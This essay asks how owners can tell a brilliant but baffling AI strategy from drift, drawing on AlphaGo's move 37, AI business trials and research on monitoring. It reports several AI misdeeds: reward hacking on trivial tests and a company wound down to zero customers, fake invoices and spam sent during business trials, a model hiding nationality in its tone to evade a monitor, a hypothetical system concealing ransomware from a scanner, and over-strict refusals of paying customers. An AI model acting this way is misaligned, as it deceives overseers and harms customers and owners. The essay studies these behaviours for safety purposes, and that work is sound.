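# When an AI-run organization's superhuman strategy is mistaken for misalignment

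## The problem: a good strategy that looks like a fault

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI systems make the main decisions. Its principals are the people it should act for, such as owners, a board or a government. If the AI systems plan better than the principals can, some of their plans will look strange to the principals. But principals would also expect strange plans from an organization that no longer works for them. A monitor that looks for unusual conduct flags both kinds of plan, so an organization could come under suspicion for being good at its job. The board game Go provides a small, well-documented case of the same confusion.

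### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. *From games to biology and beyond*, by DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026), puts the audience at more than 200 million.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 lines by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the side facing the centre, to press Lee's stone toward the edge. Shoulder hits are ordinary moves, but players learn early on to use them on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo used this one on the fifth. According to the usual teaching, a shoulder hit that far from the edge gives the opponent too much safe territory along the side in return for influence in the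 centre, which is hard to value.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, and two of the accounts concern this move. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and was in Seoul, recalled that shocked players suspected a mistake by the DeepMind engineer who sat at the board and copied the program's moves from a screen. Marc Lanctot watched from DeepMind's London office, where a colleague who knew both the game and AlphaGo's technology was explaining the moves to staff. The colleague paused, taken aback, and then tried to work out why the program had chosen the move. Knowing how the program worked did not help them much, and the staff spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go and what AlphaGo's plan might be.

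People often take the one-in-ten-thousand figure attached to the move for AlphaGo's estimate of how good it was. Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo as two neural networks joined to a search procedure. The policy network proposes moves, and the value network predicts who will win from a given position. The designers first trained the system on thousands of expert human games, then had it improve by playing against versions of itself. *Move 37*, a glossary entry from Envisioning, correctly describes the figure as the policy network's estimate of the chance that a human player would choose the move. AlphaGo evaluated the move's quality separately, by searching through likely continuations for the move that gave it the best chance of winning. The move was rated very unlikely for a human but good for winning, so a monitor with access only to the first estimate would have reported a malfunction.

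The move was sound, not a malfunction. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. AlphaGo won that game and took the match four games to one, and Silver says the idea is now part of ordinary Go knowledge. Hassabis also calls the move decisive, which is probably too strong. Modern Go programs, which play better than AlphaGo did in 2016, rate it as one of several good moves, and their estimate of who was winning hardly changes after it. The move was therefore less exceptional than its reputation suggests, but it is still a useful example because some of the best-qualified observers in the world mistook it for a blunder or a clerical slip.

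### A freight company sells its best depots

Suppose that AI systems run a freight company, setting its prices, routing its trucks and signing its leases. The owners have been content for some years. Then the company sells its most profitable depots and spends the money on rights to cold-storage space. When the owners ask why, they receive forecasts and contract models they have no way to evaluate, and after a week of reading they still cannot see the point. The company is pursuing a novel strategy, a plan that competent humans would not have proposed and cannot readily evaluate.

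The owners have three explanations to choose from.

It may be a good plan. Perhaps the depots earn their profits from a few shippers who are about to leave, buyers still price the depots on last year's earnings, and refrigerated space will soon be scarce.

The strategy may be a plain error. The systems are still trying to serve the owners, but somebody mislabelled a column in a market database, so demand for cold storage looks ten times larger than it is.

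Or it may be drift, the movement of an organization's conduct away from what its principals want. One cause of drift is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure of success in a way its designers did not want. If the owners judge the systems by annual profit, selling the best depots raises profit this year but hurts the company over the next decade. Dharna and colleagues distinguish this kind of reward hacking, where the score itself is flawed, from a kind where the score is reasonable but the environment has a flaw that can be exploited. In the freight company, that flaw might be a bug in the accounting software that books every sale twice. Drift can also occur without a faulty score. For example, the storage contracts might happen to contain terms that make the present AI systems very expensive to replace.

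In the first month, all of these look alike to the owners because the same depots change hands and the same money leaves the same account.

Anomaly detection flags conduct that lies far from a record of normal conduct, called the baseline. The freight company's baseline might contain ten years of its own and its competitors' decisions. No haulier in that record sells its best depots to buy refrigerated space, so a monitor that uses anomaly detection will flag the plan, however exactly it computes distance. The flag is correct if the company has drifted. A flag on a company that has not drifted is a false positive, whether the plan is good or a plain error, although the owners would be very glad to have an error flagged. They had already noticed that the plan was unusual, so after the flag they still have to find out which explanation is true.

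### Wisdom and loyalty

The owners' worry contains two separate questions. The wisdom question is whether the strategy will work, and the loyalty question is whether the organization is pursuing it to serve its principals' goals.

A good plan passes both the wisdom question and the loyalty question. A plain error fails only the wisdom question. Drift fails the loyalty question whether or not the plan is wise, because a disloyal organization can still plan well. Owners have more to fear from a drifted company with an excellent plan than from one with a foolish plan. Judging how clever a plan is therefore can't settle whether the company is loyal. Even if cold storage is certain to boom, the company may be buying it for someone else's benefit, and a wrong forecast may be an honest mistake.

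The remedies also differ. If the cause is an error, the owners should correct the data and keep the systems. If it is drift, they should stop the sale and remove the systems from the decision, and perhaps from the company. If the plan is good, they should let it proceed without delay, because a plan that depends on selling before others notice may be worthless after a three-month inquiry. Owners who treat every flag as drift will sometimes remove systems that manage the company better than anyone before them, but if they dismiss flags because the systems have been right before, they will eventually miss a real fault.

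Judging whether the strategy is wise takes different evidence from judging whether the AI systems are loyal. A specialist in refrigerated logistics might be able to help with the first question. The second requires evidence of what the systems are aiming at, such as who gains from the contracts or whether the plan changes when the owners change the measure of success. People disagree about whether principals can settle the question of loyalty while the question of wisdom stays open.

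### Where Go stops being a guide

Go has a fixed and fully stated win condition, and everyone involved agreed on it before the game. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and had trained it to win, so nobody had reason to ask whose side the program was on. The only open question was whether its strategy was wise, and people could tell from the result the same day.

An organization's purpose has no such definition. The owners of the freight company want profit, but that leaves open over what period, at what risk of ruin, and how many drivers they would lay off for it. It also leaves open whether they want to own a freight company or would accept any profitable business. Few owners have written down answers to all these questions, and some will discover what they wanted only after the depots are gone. So, unlike in Go, a strategy can be brilliant by the stated goal and still betray goals the owners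 never stated.

Dharna and colleagues make much the same distinction. They say systems like AlphaGo show what powerful optimization can do with a well-specified goal, but when the objective is only "a rough proxy for what we actually care about", the same inventiveness can lead to reward hacking. Move 37 is good evidence that experts can mistake a sound strategy for a fault, but much weaker evidence that a baffling strategy in a company deserves the benefit of the doubt, because companies give their AI systems a proxy far more often than a well-specified goal like winning a game.

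### How far AI-run businesses have got

The freight company is still hypothetical. At least four groups published trials of AI-run businesses in 2026, and none reported a superhuman organizational strategy that somebody mistook for drift. Most of the businesses were not run well enough for the question to come up.

The most careful of the trials, *CEO-Bench* (2026), puts a language model in charge of a simulated software company for 500 simulated days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* attributes the work to researchers at Princeton University. The company starts with $1 million, and the model runs it by writing Python programs that set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add server capacity and negotiate with large customers. The model can query a database of 19 tables, covering areas such as orders, subscriptions and support tickets, and read a feed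 of customer complaints and competitors' announcements. It cannot see what customers would pay, what rivals will do next or where the economy is heading, and all of these change during the simulation. Research spending may take weeks to show a result. At the start of each simulated week, the test software wipes the model's working history except for its basic instructions and a memory file that the model keeps. The model's score is the company's cash balance at the end.

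The researchers ran 16 models three times each. The table gives the final cash from each model's best run.

| Manager | Final cash, best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15,756,408 | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 |
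| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $64,459 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $59,625 | 2 |
| GLM 5.2 | $54,327 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $43,598 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $38,166 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 |
| GLM 5.1 | $0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 |

Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, so an owner would not hand it a company on that record.

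The winner was a short list of rules that used no language model. The rules fix prices and usage quotas, concentrate on a few groups of customers and adjust server capacity to recent use. The comparison somewhat favors the rules, since the researchers searched through many settings and reported the best, while each model had three attempts. Even so, a manager that loses to fixed rules is not yet superhuman. The researchers put the most that anyone could earn in the simulation at very roughly $2.2 billion, well above what either the rules or the models earned.

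Two of the better runs resemble the freight company. GPT-5.6 Sol built up its customer base early, then wound it down until it had no customers by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 reached zero even sooner, around the middle of the simulation. The score counts only cash at the end, and the business stops existing on day 500, so running it down can be sensible by that measure, though Claude Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week and finished with more cash. Most owners would still see a software company without customers as one in collapse. If the owner wanted a going concern, which the score doesn't measure, the same conduct would be reward hacking.

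The models are also changing quickly. Among Anthropic's models, the best result was about $71,000 for Claude Opus 4.7, $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5. The 16 models do not include the newest ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Those two have, however, been tested in real commerce. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs let AI models invent businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 of capital per business and no human help, starting on November 30, 2026. All 15 businesses lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, mainly through heavy spending on advertisements. Google's Gemini 4 Neon lost an average of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra came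 first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. It spent little, and it turned paying customers away because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours very strictly. Seventy-seven hours is a very short time to judge a business, and the ranking favors the model that risks least. Still, the top score went to conduct that few owners would want, and they would need no special insight to see what is wrong with it.

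In other trials, the odd behaviour was simply bad. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it sent invoices instead, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 gathered about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. None of the models earned any revenue. An anomaly detector would have correctly flagged the invoices, which served no legitimate purpose.

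Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an AI manager named Luna and human staff. It opened in April 2026, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, could find no clear purpose for it beyond marketing the start-up. In August Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had by then forgotten the policy it had written. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). By September the shop was running at a loss, although its staff were satisfied (Schäfer, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*). Any shopkeeper could follow Luna's reasons for the dismissal, and forgetting the policy was an ordinary error.

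Skyfall AI has gone furthest in using AI to run real companies. In July 2026 the start-up announced that it would buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million, let its AI run much of it, and aim to double the revenue within six months (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). By November it owned three businesses, all under a network of AI agents named Steve. Monthly revenue had grown by 127.7% at one and was 3% below its level at purchase at another, while the third was too new to judge (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). More than doubling a company's revenue is a good result by human standards, but the decisions that Skyfall has described are easy to follow. Steve tested several versions of its customer emails and kept the ones that worked best. When two agents kept passing the same website update back and forth,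 Steve changed its own rules to have a coordinating agent settle such disputes.

Skyfall AI says that software checks each action Steve proposes against the owner's rules, and some further rules that the system has learned, before the action goes ahead. Depending on the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers, the software allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, holds it for approval or blocks it. An owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and ask to see anything larger. This works well for refunds because the owner can judge a $200 refund. A proposal to sell a freight company's best depots would also go to the owner for approval, with a forecast and a confidence level attached, but the owner would be no better able to judge it than before.

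## The view that surprise is what competence looks like from outside

An owner who cannot judge the plan to sell the depots might approve it anyway, on the view that competent plans look surprising to less competent people. On this view, an owner who treats surprise as a symptom of drift will block the plans that make the AI systems worth having. The case for this view comes partly from games between unequal players and partly from how investors treat human firms with unusual strategies.

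### Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a mind greater than a human one. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of the rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to see this as a general problem, because an author can't work out what a much smarter character would do.

Arbital is a reference site on mathematics and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its article *Vinge's Principle* turns the writer's difficulty into a rule that, where a domain is too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making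 those moves yourself. So if you can't play that well, you can't always predict its moves. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the same argument as a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

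The principle has limits. Most adults can play perfect tic-tac-toe, so no program can outplay them at it. The argument also assumes that the observer has neither machine help nor unlimited time, since anyone with unlimited time could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. And it only rules out predicting every move exactly. Yampolskiy allows that statistical predictions can still do better than chance, and a chess amateur will guess many of a champion's moves because some positions have one obvious reply. A superhuman freight company would likewise send most of its trucks down roads its owners would have chosen. The principle gives owners reason to expect some surprises, but not to be baffled every day.

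An observer who cannot predict a skilled player's moves may still be able to predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. As an observer becomes more convinced of a player's skill, they become less sure of the next move and more sure of the result.

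### How surprising is a one-in-ten-thousand move?

Information theory has a standard measure of surprise. If an observer gave an event probability *p* before it happened, the surprise is

surprise = −log₂ *p*

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit. If a chess player has 20 legal moves and the observer thinks them equally likely, whichever one the player makes carries about 4.3 bits. A one-in-ten-thousand move, the figure attached to AlphaGo's move 37, carries −log₂(0.0001), or about 13.3 bits. That is slightly more surprising than 13 heads in a row.

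The formula depends only on *p*, the probability the observer assigned to the move, and not on how good the move was. A brilliant sacrifice and a blunder therefore carry the same 13 bits if the observer thought them equally unlikely.

An Arbital thought experiment compares Deep Blue with a player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your expectations for the next move are therefore the same whichever player you face, and an unlikely move is equally surprising, measured in bits, from either. But a very unlikely move from Deep Blue should make you expect to lose sooner, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one picked by chance and should make you expect to win sooner. Yudkowsky's October 2008 post *Expected Creative Surprises* describes the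 unpredictability of intelligence as a special kind of surprise, quite unlike noise. The difference lies in how the player chose the move, which a monitor that records only the surprise cannot detect.

### When a stronger player seems to make a mistake

Deep Blue estimates each legal move's chance of winning and plays the move with the highest estimate. Suppose you expected move *x*, and it played *z*, which looks like a mistake. It must have rated *z* above *x*, so either *x* is worse than you thought or *z* is better. It also rated *z* above every other legal move, including all the others you had ranked higher. You are unlikely to have overrated all of them, so the most likely explanation is that *z* has some merit you missed. RandomBlue doesn't compare moves, so its choice of *z* gives you no such evidence.

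The reliability of this inference depends on the gap in skill between player and observer. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a player as instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if its strategy always does at least as well by its own preferences as the best strategy you can think of. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares two chess engines. One from 1985 might lose to a decent amateur and might have a visible weakness, such as moving its queen too often. An amateur watching an engine from 2015 can find no such weakness, and if the amateur thinks it has blundered, the amateur is almost certainly wrong. A grandmaster with hours to study the position had better grounds to object, and Arbital allowed that when a move by the engines of that time looked like a mistake to an expert, it might be one.

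In its strongest form, the view is that if the AI systems are as far ahead of the freight company's owners as a modern chess engine is of an amateur, the owners' sense that a plan is foolish is very weak evidence that it is. An amateur who vetoed every engine move that looked wrong would drag the engine's play down toward their own level, because they would be vetoing exactly the moves whose merits they had missed. Owners who vetoed every plan that baffled them would lower their company's performance in the same way.

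### What the owners would have to know first

In Yudkowsky's example, the passenger in the car must already know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the city. Each of these is much harder to establish for a company than for a friend or a chess engine.

A chess engine's skill can be judged over thousands of games with clear results, but a company sells its best depots only once. Snyder, Wuebker and Zenger, in *Average Treatment Effects and Unique Strategies*, point out that strategic decisions are typically one-shot and closely tied to a firm's other choices, so an average over many firms may be a poor guide to any one of them. Skill may also not carry over from one domain to another. Ten good years of routing trucks are weak evidence of good judgment about the market for cold storage. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*,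 makes a related point about chess programs: a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The AI managers in CEO-Bench, which lost to a short list of fixed rules, had not yet shown enough skill in any domain of business to justify trusting their surprising decisions.

Unpredictability alone does not show that an AI system is skilled. The system may search among options that people handle badly and still be less competent than people overall. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be seen this way. Such a system would baffle its owners just as a superhuman one would.

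Companies as a class do not warrant the deference given to a chess engine's surprising moves either. Arbital notes that a firm's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or corrects some other mistake that many investors had recognized from outside for years.

The friend's knowledge of the city stands for the accuracy of the company's data. Even a first-rate planner can make bad plans if a column in its database is mislabelled, just as a first-rate driver can get lost with a map of the wrong town.

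The friend's wish to reach the airport matters most, because a skilled planner can be disloyal. Arbital defines efficiency by the player's own preferences, and its standard example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence that wants only as many paperclips as possible. In the Deep Blue example, the person watching is the opponent, so an unexpectedly good move is bad news. A brilliant surprise should reassure the freight company's owners only if they already know that the AI systems are on their side. The inference from apparent error can therefore help with the wisdom question but not with the loyalty question, because it already assumes an answer to that one.

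Yudkowsky, who did most to develop these ideas, treats them as a warning. In an example on Arbital, someone in the 11th century is shown a complete design for an air conditioner. Without knowing the physics, they would not recognize it as a way to cool a house. Similarly, a system that knows enough facts we don't could win in ways we wouldn't recognize as winning, and if its goals were not ours, we would have no chance to object in time. Yudkowsky concludes that people have to determine a system's goals from its design, because they won't be able to do so by vetting its moves. Yampolskiy is more pessimistic and concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible, though safer AI remains possible. Neither argument gives owners a reason to be less concerned when they don't understand a plan.

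### The lemons problem in strategy

The theory so far concerns a hypothetical gap in ability. Human firms have a real but smaller gap, because managers usually know far more about their strategy than shareholders do. In *The Lemons Problem in Markets for Strategy*, Benner and Zenger (2016) argue that this gap leads shareholders to undervalue good strategies and leads loyal managers to abandon them.

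Their argument starts from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Suppose half the used cars in a town are sound and worth $10,000, and the other half are "lemons" worth $4,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer about $7,000. At that price the owners of sound cars would rather keep them, so only lemons remain for sale and the price drops to $4,000. Economists call this adverse selection. With many grades of quality, it happens in steps: the best cars leave the market, the average quality falls, buyers offer less, and the next best cars leave too.

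Benner and Zenger treat the stock market as a market for strategies. Someone who buys a share buys a claim on what the firm's strategy will earn, so they must forecast how well it will work. The managers know more about the strategy, but investors cannot simply trust what they say, because managers gain by talking up their plans and may sincerely overrate them. Investors therefore pay less for a strategy they find hard to evaluate, much as the car buyers pay less for a car they find hard to evaluate.

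A car's owner can only sell the car they have, but managers choose their strategy, and that choice affects how hard it is for investors to evaluate. Benner and Zenger argue that more valuable strategies tend to be harder to evaluate. Rivals can copy a strategy that everyone understands, which eliminates the extra profit. A strategy that stays profitable for years is therefore likely to be unusual or complicated, which makes it expensive to analyze. Managers often have to choose between a better strategy that investors will undervalue and an ordinary one that investors will price fairly. Benner and Zenger expect many well-meaning managers to drift toward the ordinary one, though they don't expect good strategies to vanish entirely.

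Monsanto faced this pressure in 1999. The company combined pharmaceuticals, farm chemicals and agricultural biotechnology because it believed the businesses could share research. An analyst at the brokerage PaineWebber wrote that evaluating Monsanto properly required experts in all three industries, that Wall Street analyzed each industry separately, and that even coordinating the experts' schedules took a lot of effort. The analyst concluded that Monsanto would probably have to change its structure "to be more properly analyzed and valued." The analyst also thought the combination was not working, and may have been right, but the argument about schedules would have applied equally to a brilliant strategy.

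Most research on corporate governance deals with managers who serve themselves at the owners' expense, a form of drift that economists call moral hazard. Benner and Zenger argue that remedies for disloyalty can backfire when managers are loyal, which is their most useful point for AI-run organizations. Stock options tie a manager's pay to the share price, which should motivate a lazy or selfish manager but also cuts the pay of a loyal one whose strategy investors can't follow. Independent directors can monitor management impartially, but they usually know less about the business than insiders do, so they may side with investors against an unfamiliar plan.

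Owners of an AI-run organization could easily repeat this mistake. If fear of drift leads them to reward the AI systems for plans that reviewers rate highly, the systems will tend to propose plans that reviewers can follow. The owners would then see fewer surprises but would not know whether the company had become more loyal or merely less ambitious.

Benner and Zenger also describe a case in which being misunderstood helps. If investors had recognized in the early 1980s how good Wal-Mart's strategy was, the resulting high share price would have encouraged rivals to copy the strategy while they still had a chance of catching up. So a loyal company can have a good reason to keep its strategy obscure, which is awkward for owners because a disloyal company would want obscurity too.

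### Are unusual strategies worth more?

Benner and Zenger's paper is a theoretical argument that draws on data from other studies. Its main evidence comes from *Corporate Strategy, Analyst Coverage, and the Uniqueness Paradox* (Litov, Moreton and Zenger, 2012), which covers US listed companies from 1985 to 2007. *Strategy* (Zenger, 2013), an article for managers, gives the number of companies as 7,630 and explains the method. US statistics assign every line of business an industry code. The researchers compared how each company's sales were spread across these codes with the average for its industry. The further a company was from the average, the more unique they considered its strategy. They measured complexity separately, by counting the codes in which the company did business.

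They then looked at the securities analysts who study companies and advise investors. Companies with unusual strategies attracted fewer analysts, and the analysts who did follow them covered fewer other companies, a sign that the work took longer. On average, the market valued companies with unique strategies more highly than others, but the premium would have been larger if more analysts had covered them. Benner and Zenger call this a "discounted premium." The uniqueness paradox is that uniqueness makes a strategy more valuable but also makes investors reluctant to pay for it.

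The premium gives limited support to the view that unusual conduct is often a sign of competence. The measure captures how unusual a company's mix of industries is, but an unusual mix can be easy to understand, and a company in a single industry can have a baffling plan. Successful companies may also be freer to branch out, so high value may cause some of the uniqueness. Because the premium is a market price, it does show that investors were on balance willing to pay extra for unusual companies. Hoberg and Phillips likewise find that firms with more unique products have higher stock market valuations than their peers. Investors seem less hostile to the unfamiliar than the Monsanto story suggests.

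Conforming also has disadvantages. YFile, a York University news site, reports that Majid Majzoubi and colleagues studied more than 7,600 US public firms over a 25-year period. Firms that resembled their industry's leading company could expect more attention from analysts but less favorable recommendations, because they looked worse next to the leader.

Analysts who struggle to evaluate a firm also tend to follow one another. *Corporate strategy uniqueness, analyst herding, and financing constraints*, a 2020 study, finds more herding around firms with unique strategies. Owners who ask five reviewers about a strange plan should therefore not treat five matching verdicts as independent.

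Some owners handle unusual strategies better than others. *Standing out from the crowd* (Oehmichen et al., 2021) examined about 900 listed US companies over twelve years and found that "dedicated" investors, such as pension funds that hold shares for the long term and study the companies they own, encourage unique strategies. The effect was strongest in industries where companies are hard to evaluate, for instance because profits vary widely. Benner and Zenger had predicted something similar and also proposed private ownership as a remedy. When Koch Industries bought the paper and building-products company Georgia-Pacific in 2005, the *Financial Times* described the target as an awkward mix of assets that traded for less than its parts were worth. These investors have enough at stake to pay for a close look at a strategy rather than approve it on trust, and they can wait for results. If a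 strategy is beyond human understanding, a close look won't help, and they can only wait.

### Why investors may be right to be wary

The buyers in Akerlof's market are being reasonable, because someone who paid $10,000 for every car in the town, sound or not, would lose an average of $3,000 a car. Similarly, investors can be right to mark down hard-to-evaluate strategies as a group and still undervalue the good ones.

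Plenty of hard-to-assess strategies are bad. Zenger expects such strategies to be uncommon, since nobody would want them, but his own account of the dot-com boom suggests otherwise. In the late 1990s, scores of internet start-ups sold shares by telling a strategic story, often with no revenue and almost always with only a vague idea of how they would make money. Analysts had little to go on, so they counted visits to the companies' websites, and managers tried to attract more of them. When the boom ended, many of the strategies turned out to be very weak.

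Investors can also overvalue what they don't understand. Simmons (2024), in *Why Investors Throw Money at Eccentric CEOs*, describes a study by Paul Gouvard, Amir Goldberg and Sameer Srivastava of more than 60,000 quarterly earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, from 2008 to 2016. The researchers used a language model that places words with similar meanings close together to measure how much each company's way of talking differed from its competitors'. Analysts forecast higher earnings for the companies that talked most unusually, and those companies then fell short of the forecasts. The fifth of companies with the most unusual talk got the largest unearned boost, so even extreme strangeness did not count against them.

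This does not directly contradict Litov and colleagues, who measured what companies did, not how their executives talked. Any chief executive can learn to sound like a visionary within months, far less time than the years it takes to build an unusual combination of businesses. But it shows what happens when people apply the inference from apparent error without checking its premises. Goldberg's example is WeWork, which rented out shared office space, an established business, under a founder who talked about living forever and walked barefoot around Manhattan. Experienced investors reasoned, in Goldberg's words, "We don't get it, so it must be genius," until the company filed to sell shares to the public and people examined its finances.

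The analysts' boost was also larger for chief executives whose strange behavior imitated that of celebrated innovators. An AI system that depends on its owners' approval could likewise learn to seem strange in ways they admire. If owners trust plans because they are baffling, the system can win their trust with a baffling plan that has no merit.

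## The view that a strategy nobody can follow should not be used

Owners who refuse to act on any plan they can't understand are protected from baffling plans that have no merit or that serve somebody else, but they also give up the ones that would have made them rich. Some researchers think this trade will be worth making, and they would make it early, by training AI systems that seldom come up with baffling plans. This would also help a monitor, because a baffling plan is more likely to be a fault if the company rarely produces baffling plans that are good.

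### The spotlight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, makes the fullest case for the trade. AlphaGo showed that a trained system will not keep to strategies that human experts can understand. One response is to expand the range of strategies humans can understand through scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system, usually with AI help. The researchers favor that work but suspect it may not go far enough, so they propose keeping the system to strategies that experts can understand.

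Outside games like Go, the reward may be wrong, and a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands may be either a discovery or a bad strategy so unlike anything the designers had in mind that their measure of success fails on it. The score is high in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is true. Farquhar and colleagues warn against assuming that people will notice they are in this position, let alone work out the answer.

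Developers usually patch reward hacking by changing the reward so that it no longer rewards the bad conduct they have noticed. This fails if they don't notice the conduct. The researchers imagine an AI system that learns to make money with a computer and discovers that it can send out ransomware. A basic scanner catches the malicious code. But if the developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in training, the system may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, making the misconduct harder to see than before.

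### How MONA works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system acts, receives a number, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high numbers. At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because later rewards count toward earlier actions, training can produce long chains of actions that bring a reward only at the end, including chains that no human would think of.

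MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The myopic part deletes everything after the first term, so training favors the action with the highest r₀. A system trained only on that would never invest in anything. The researchers therefore add an approval term:

r₀ + A

A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will improve future prospects. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but it learns this from the overseer's foresight rather than its own.

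Suppose leasing a new warehouse would cost the freight company $1 million this year and bring in $3 million next year, and γ is 0.9. The ordinary sum, in millions, is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so training encourages the lease. The myopic sum is −1, so training discourages it. Under MONA, owners who understand the lease might value its future benefits at $2.5 million, which raises the sum to 1.5, so training encourages it again. Now suppose that selling the depots also costs $1 million this year and pays off through a chain of later moves that the owners cannot foresee. Because they give the sale no approval, the sum stays at −1 and training discourages it, whether the chain ends in honest profits or in an accounting trick.

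The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. If the owners waited for the year's results and approved whatever had improved them, they would be putting the deleted terms back. They can otherwise put as much effort as they like into their forecasts, which the researchers suggest could draw on whole research projects.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score only by combining two or more steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove, using causal diagrams, that a MONA-trained system has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for instance by misleading the overseer.

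### Three experiments

The researchers built three small tasks in which cheating takes more than one step, and compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on each. In the two language-model tasks, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from the second step counted toward the first.

In the first task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The model was also rewarded for how many of the tests its program passed, with a small penalty for length. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but nearly useless. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with the already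 sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA-trained model sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on good tests that the researchers had held back. The task was artificial in that the researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave room for learning.

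In the subtler loan task, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A monitor, also a language model, penalized any hint of nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while cash flow matched the right answer 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

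MONA reached about 0.4 and ordinary training went well above that, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize in either case. The ordinarily trained model was hiding nationality in its tone. Given a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the debt burden as very low, but it stressed how little money was left over when an otherwise identical applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The researchers also once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and it still hid the information. So the monitor probably did not cause the hiding, and the researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

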